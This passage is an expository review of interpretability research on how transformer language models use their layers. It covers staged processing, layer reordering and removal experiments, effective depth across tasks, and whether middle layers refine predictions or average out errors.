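The evidence for these stages varies in strength. For the first stage, it includes an attention head in the third layer of a Pythia model that copies information from the earlier pieces of a long word to its last piece. The falling share of attention to the previous five tokens is weaker evidence because, as Csordás and colleagues point out, it may only mean that later layers attend to a wider range of text. The evidence for the second stage depends partly on the plain logit lens, which misses predictions that a layer stores in a different format from the final layer's.

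To study the last two stages, Lad and colleagues multiplied the output vector of each feed-forward unit by the unembedding. Some units strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, and others strongly lower them. Units that raise scores appear around the model's midpoint and are most common at about 85% of its depth. In the largest GPT-2, a probe that read several of these units predicted whether a word would end in "-ing" better than probes that read only one. The researchers take this as a sign that the units jointly predict the next token, although a probe with more inputs usually does better.

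Abstraction grows only in the second stage, which moves from grammar towards meaning. The last two stages turn meaning into a choice of token. Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries are fuzzy and the stages can overlap. The published version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), presents the whole scheme as a hypothesis.

### Running the middle layers in the wrong order

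In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) went beyond deleting a single layer and changed many middle layers of Llama 2 7B at once, leaving the first and last layers in place. Among the versions that ran each layer at most once, random order did the least damage, followed by reverse order. Running the layers in parallel, so that none received another's output, was worse, and skipping them was worse still. Replacing them all with copies of the centre layer did by far the most damage.

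Layers can therefore contribute even when they receive input from a layer that doesn't normally precede them, which suggests that they share a format. Order still matters somewhat, since a random order preserves more of the original layer sequence than a reversed one.

The parallel result is harder to interpret because Sun and colleagues averaged the outputs of the $M$ layers. If $F_j$ is what layer $j$ adds, the state becomes

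$$h + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}F_j(h),$$

so the total change shrinks by a factor of $M$. This may explain why the parallel version did worse than reverse order, which surprised the researchers. Running the same parallel layers for three rounds, each on the result of the last, did less damage than any other change, even random order. The best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to $M$. Sun and colleagues suggest that some layers contribute only once others have done their work. But repetition also restores the size of the change, and that alone could produce the proportion they found.

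Because the copies failed, they conclude that the middle layers do different things. But in their measurements, repeating one layer pushed the states outside the range that later layers normally receive, which suggests another cause for the failure. According to *No Free Swap* (2026), swapping tests whether order matters, while replacement tests whether two layers are equivalent, and the two measures can disagree.

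Scores declined slowly on questions about everyday situations and fastest on science exam questions and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In one example, the parallel version set up the right calculations for the price of three sets of clothes but worked out 3 × 16.50 as 50.50. Exact arithmetic seems to need the layers to run in order, even when the model can choose the right method without that.

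### How much later layers build on earlier ones

Csordás and colleagues measured this dependence directly in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They skipped one layer at a time on ten GSM8K problems and recorded how much each later layer's addition changed. If layer $m$ normally adds $F_m$ and adds $\tilde F_m$ after the skip, the effect is

$$\frac{\lVert F_m - \tilde F_m\rVert}{\lVert F_m\rVert}.$$

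Skipping a layer in the first half considerably changed what later layers added, while skipping one in the second half changed it little, even though layers in both halves mattered about equally for the current output. The layers in the second half seem to adjust the same prediction largely independently of one another.

In another version, the researchers skipped the layer only at earlier positions and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. Any state below the final one can in principle help predict later tokens, but in these problems nearly all of that help came from the first half. The logit lens's predictions began to approach the final output at about the same depth. This is what one would expect if the network first built features and then refined a prediction.

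If more depth added levels of processing, a deeper model should have some that a shallower one lacks. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps from every layer of the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the 48-layer 14B version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the larger model looked like a stretched version of the smaller one. But the measure gives most weight to whatever varies most in a state, so it could miss a new computation that occupies only a few directions.

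### Do harder problems use more layers?

A problem with more steps should also need more levels. To test this, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect $e_\ell$ on later positions:

$$d = \frac{\sum_{\ell}\ell\,e_\ell}{\sum_{\ell}e_\ell}.$$

The score didn't rise with the difficulty of maths problems or the number of facts a question required the model to combine. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extended the comparison to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Hu, Zhou and Zhang located the layer at which additions switch from mainly opposing the existing state to reinforcing it. This layer was usually 55 to 75% of the way through the network, regardless of the model's size and whether the task was everyday reasoning or competition maths.

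Versions trained to write long chains of reasoning showed no increase either, so their advantage seems to come from writing more steps rather than from deeper computation at each token. But Hu and colleagues admit that their measures are unstable. By one measure based on the logit lens, the smallest reasoning model reached its effective depth at layer 20 on everyday reasoning, layer 1 on school maths and layer 24 on competition maths.

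A more controlled experiment in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found some adaptation in how models use depth. It used stories whose difficulty depends only on the number of family relations the model must combine. For example, if Michael has a son called John, and John has a sister called Elizabeth, the model must complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". Every answer is one token, so the model can't write out intermediate steps.

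In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and a 14B Phi model trained for reasoning, correct answers to short stories appeared in the logit lens several layers earlier than those to long stories. Most smaller models showed no difference. Curth and colleagues suggest that Hu and colleagues missed the effect because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens. Gupta and colleagues also argue that models use depth flexibly, because the tuned lens shows that predictions of function words settle in earlier layers than predictions of content words.

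The effect became clearer when Curth and colleagues trained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. The models also began to combine relations while still reading the story. Training counted only the error on the final answer, so it could reward this early work only for its later use. This makes the early work a clear case of pre-caching. But these models lost their general ability to predict text, and the need to preserve that ability may be one reason ordinary models adapt their depth so little.

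Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on maths support the same conclusion, because they did use more layers for later steps. They used even more when they were trained to predict only the answers, rather than both the questions and the answers.

Long tasks may also depend on more of the network's layers. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (Cui and Luo, 2026) studied models that write code, search for information and analyse tables over several turns. In one coding task, skipping middle and deep layers of a 30B Qwen3 reasoning model had little effect on later tokens in the first turn but a strong effect by the fourth. The pattern recurred in other tasks and in a second model. Cui and Luo attribute it to growing complexity. However, later turns also have longer inputs, and the paper measures dependence between layers by the largest effect at any position, which tends to rise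 with the number of positions.

### Why a model can survive without a layer

Robustness to layer removal doesn't settle whether a transformer has levels of abstraction, because each layer adds its output to a shared vector, the residual stream. If layer 20 uses a feature that layer 5 wrote, the feature still reaches layer 20 when layer 12 is removed. A network that survives most deletions can't have a separate, indispensable level at each layer, but it could still have levels of abstraction if several layers contribute to each one.

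Later layers can also compensate for damage. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that neighbouring layers systematically counteract each other's additions in five of seven open models. If layer 12 normally cancels part of what layer 11 writes, it may stop doing so when layer 11 is removed. The output would then change less than the size of layer 11's contribution suggests.

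The choice of test can also hide damage. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and tested them on the same general knowledge questions in different ways. When they compared the probabilities of the listed answers, only the earliest layers seemed to matter. When the models had to write an answer, removing middle and deep layers also substantially hurt performance. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) similarly reports that models with some parts removed often could not produce an answer that they could still pick from a list.

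Removing layers does the most damage to long chains of reasoning. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, removed layers from Qwen3-8B. Its score on general knowledge questions fell gradually, while its score on competition maths fell sharply after one removal and approached zero once 10% of the layers were gone. In a separate test that limited the length of the reasoning, the model lost little after the first removal but failed after two or three. Models with layers removed often got stuck rechecking the same case or repeating the same deduction. Further training on 10,000 worked solutions didn't restore the original performance.

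This doesn't prove that the missing layers held the higher levels of reasoning. If a deletion added a 0.1% risk of a fatal error at each token, a chain of 5,000 tokens would have less than a 1% chance of avoiding one. A tiny loss of precision could therefore ruin a long solution while barely affecting a multiple-choice test.

The uneven effects of removing single layers are stronger evidence that layers do specialised work. In Song and colleagues' tests, removing any one of a few layers of Qwen3-8B, such as layer 6 or layer 23, cut accuracy on school maths by more than 50 percentage points. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) found that the same layers remain critical in Qwen and Llama models after various kinds of further training. If all the middle layers did the same job, none should matter so much more than the rest.

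### A ladder, phases or refinement

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways depth could help. Each layer could add a level of abstraction, each could take a small step along a smooth path, or many similar layers could average out one another's errors.

In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the middle layers rotated the hidden state by similar small angles for 99.6% of tokens. Most of the exceptions seemed to be the first tokens of documents. If each layer handled a different level of abstraction, the state should instead stop changing early for simple inputs and keep changing for harder ones. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer rotated the state less, while the first and last layers still rotated it by large angles.

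Averaging also predicts how the loss should fall with depth. Suppose each of $L$ layers contributes an independent error of size about $1/L$. Independent errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of their number:

$$\sqrt{L}\times\frac{1}{L}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{L}}.$$

Near the best possible output, the extra loss grows with the square of the error, so under averaging it should fall as $1/L$. For a well-trained network that follows a smooth path, the theory and small-scale experiments of Liu and colleagues give $1/L^3$. They fitted results from about 200 language models and found an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, which favours averaging.

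The match doesn't show what the layers compute, and Liu and colleagues can't exclude other mechanisms that would give the same exponent. The systematic corrections that Patrawala and colleagues found also fit poorly with independent errors. Liu and colleagues reject a hierarchy with one level per layer but accept that groups of layers may have different functions. When they traced how a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", they found an earlier group of layers that retrieves information about the landmark and a later group that extracts the city.

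A few broad phases, with gradual work inside each, fit the results better than a strict sequence of steps or uniform refinement across all layers. Uniform refinement doesn't explain why the first half of the network matters for later tokens while the second half matters mostly for the current one. Later predictions depend on content from the first half, but deleting layers can't show whether that content describes the text so far or forecasts what comes next, because deletion removes both.
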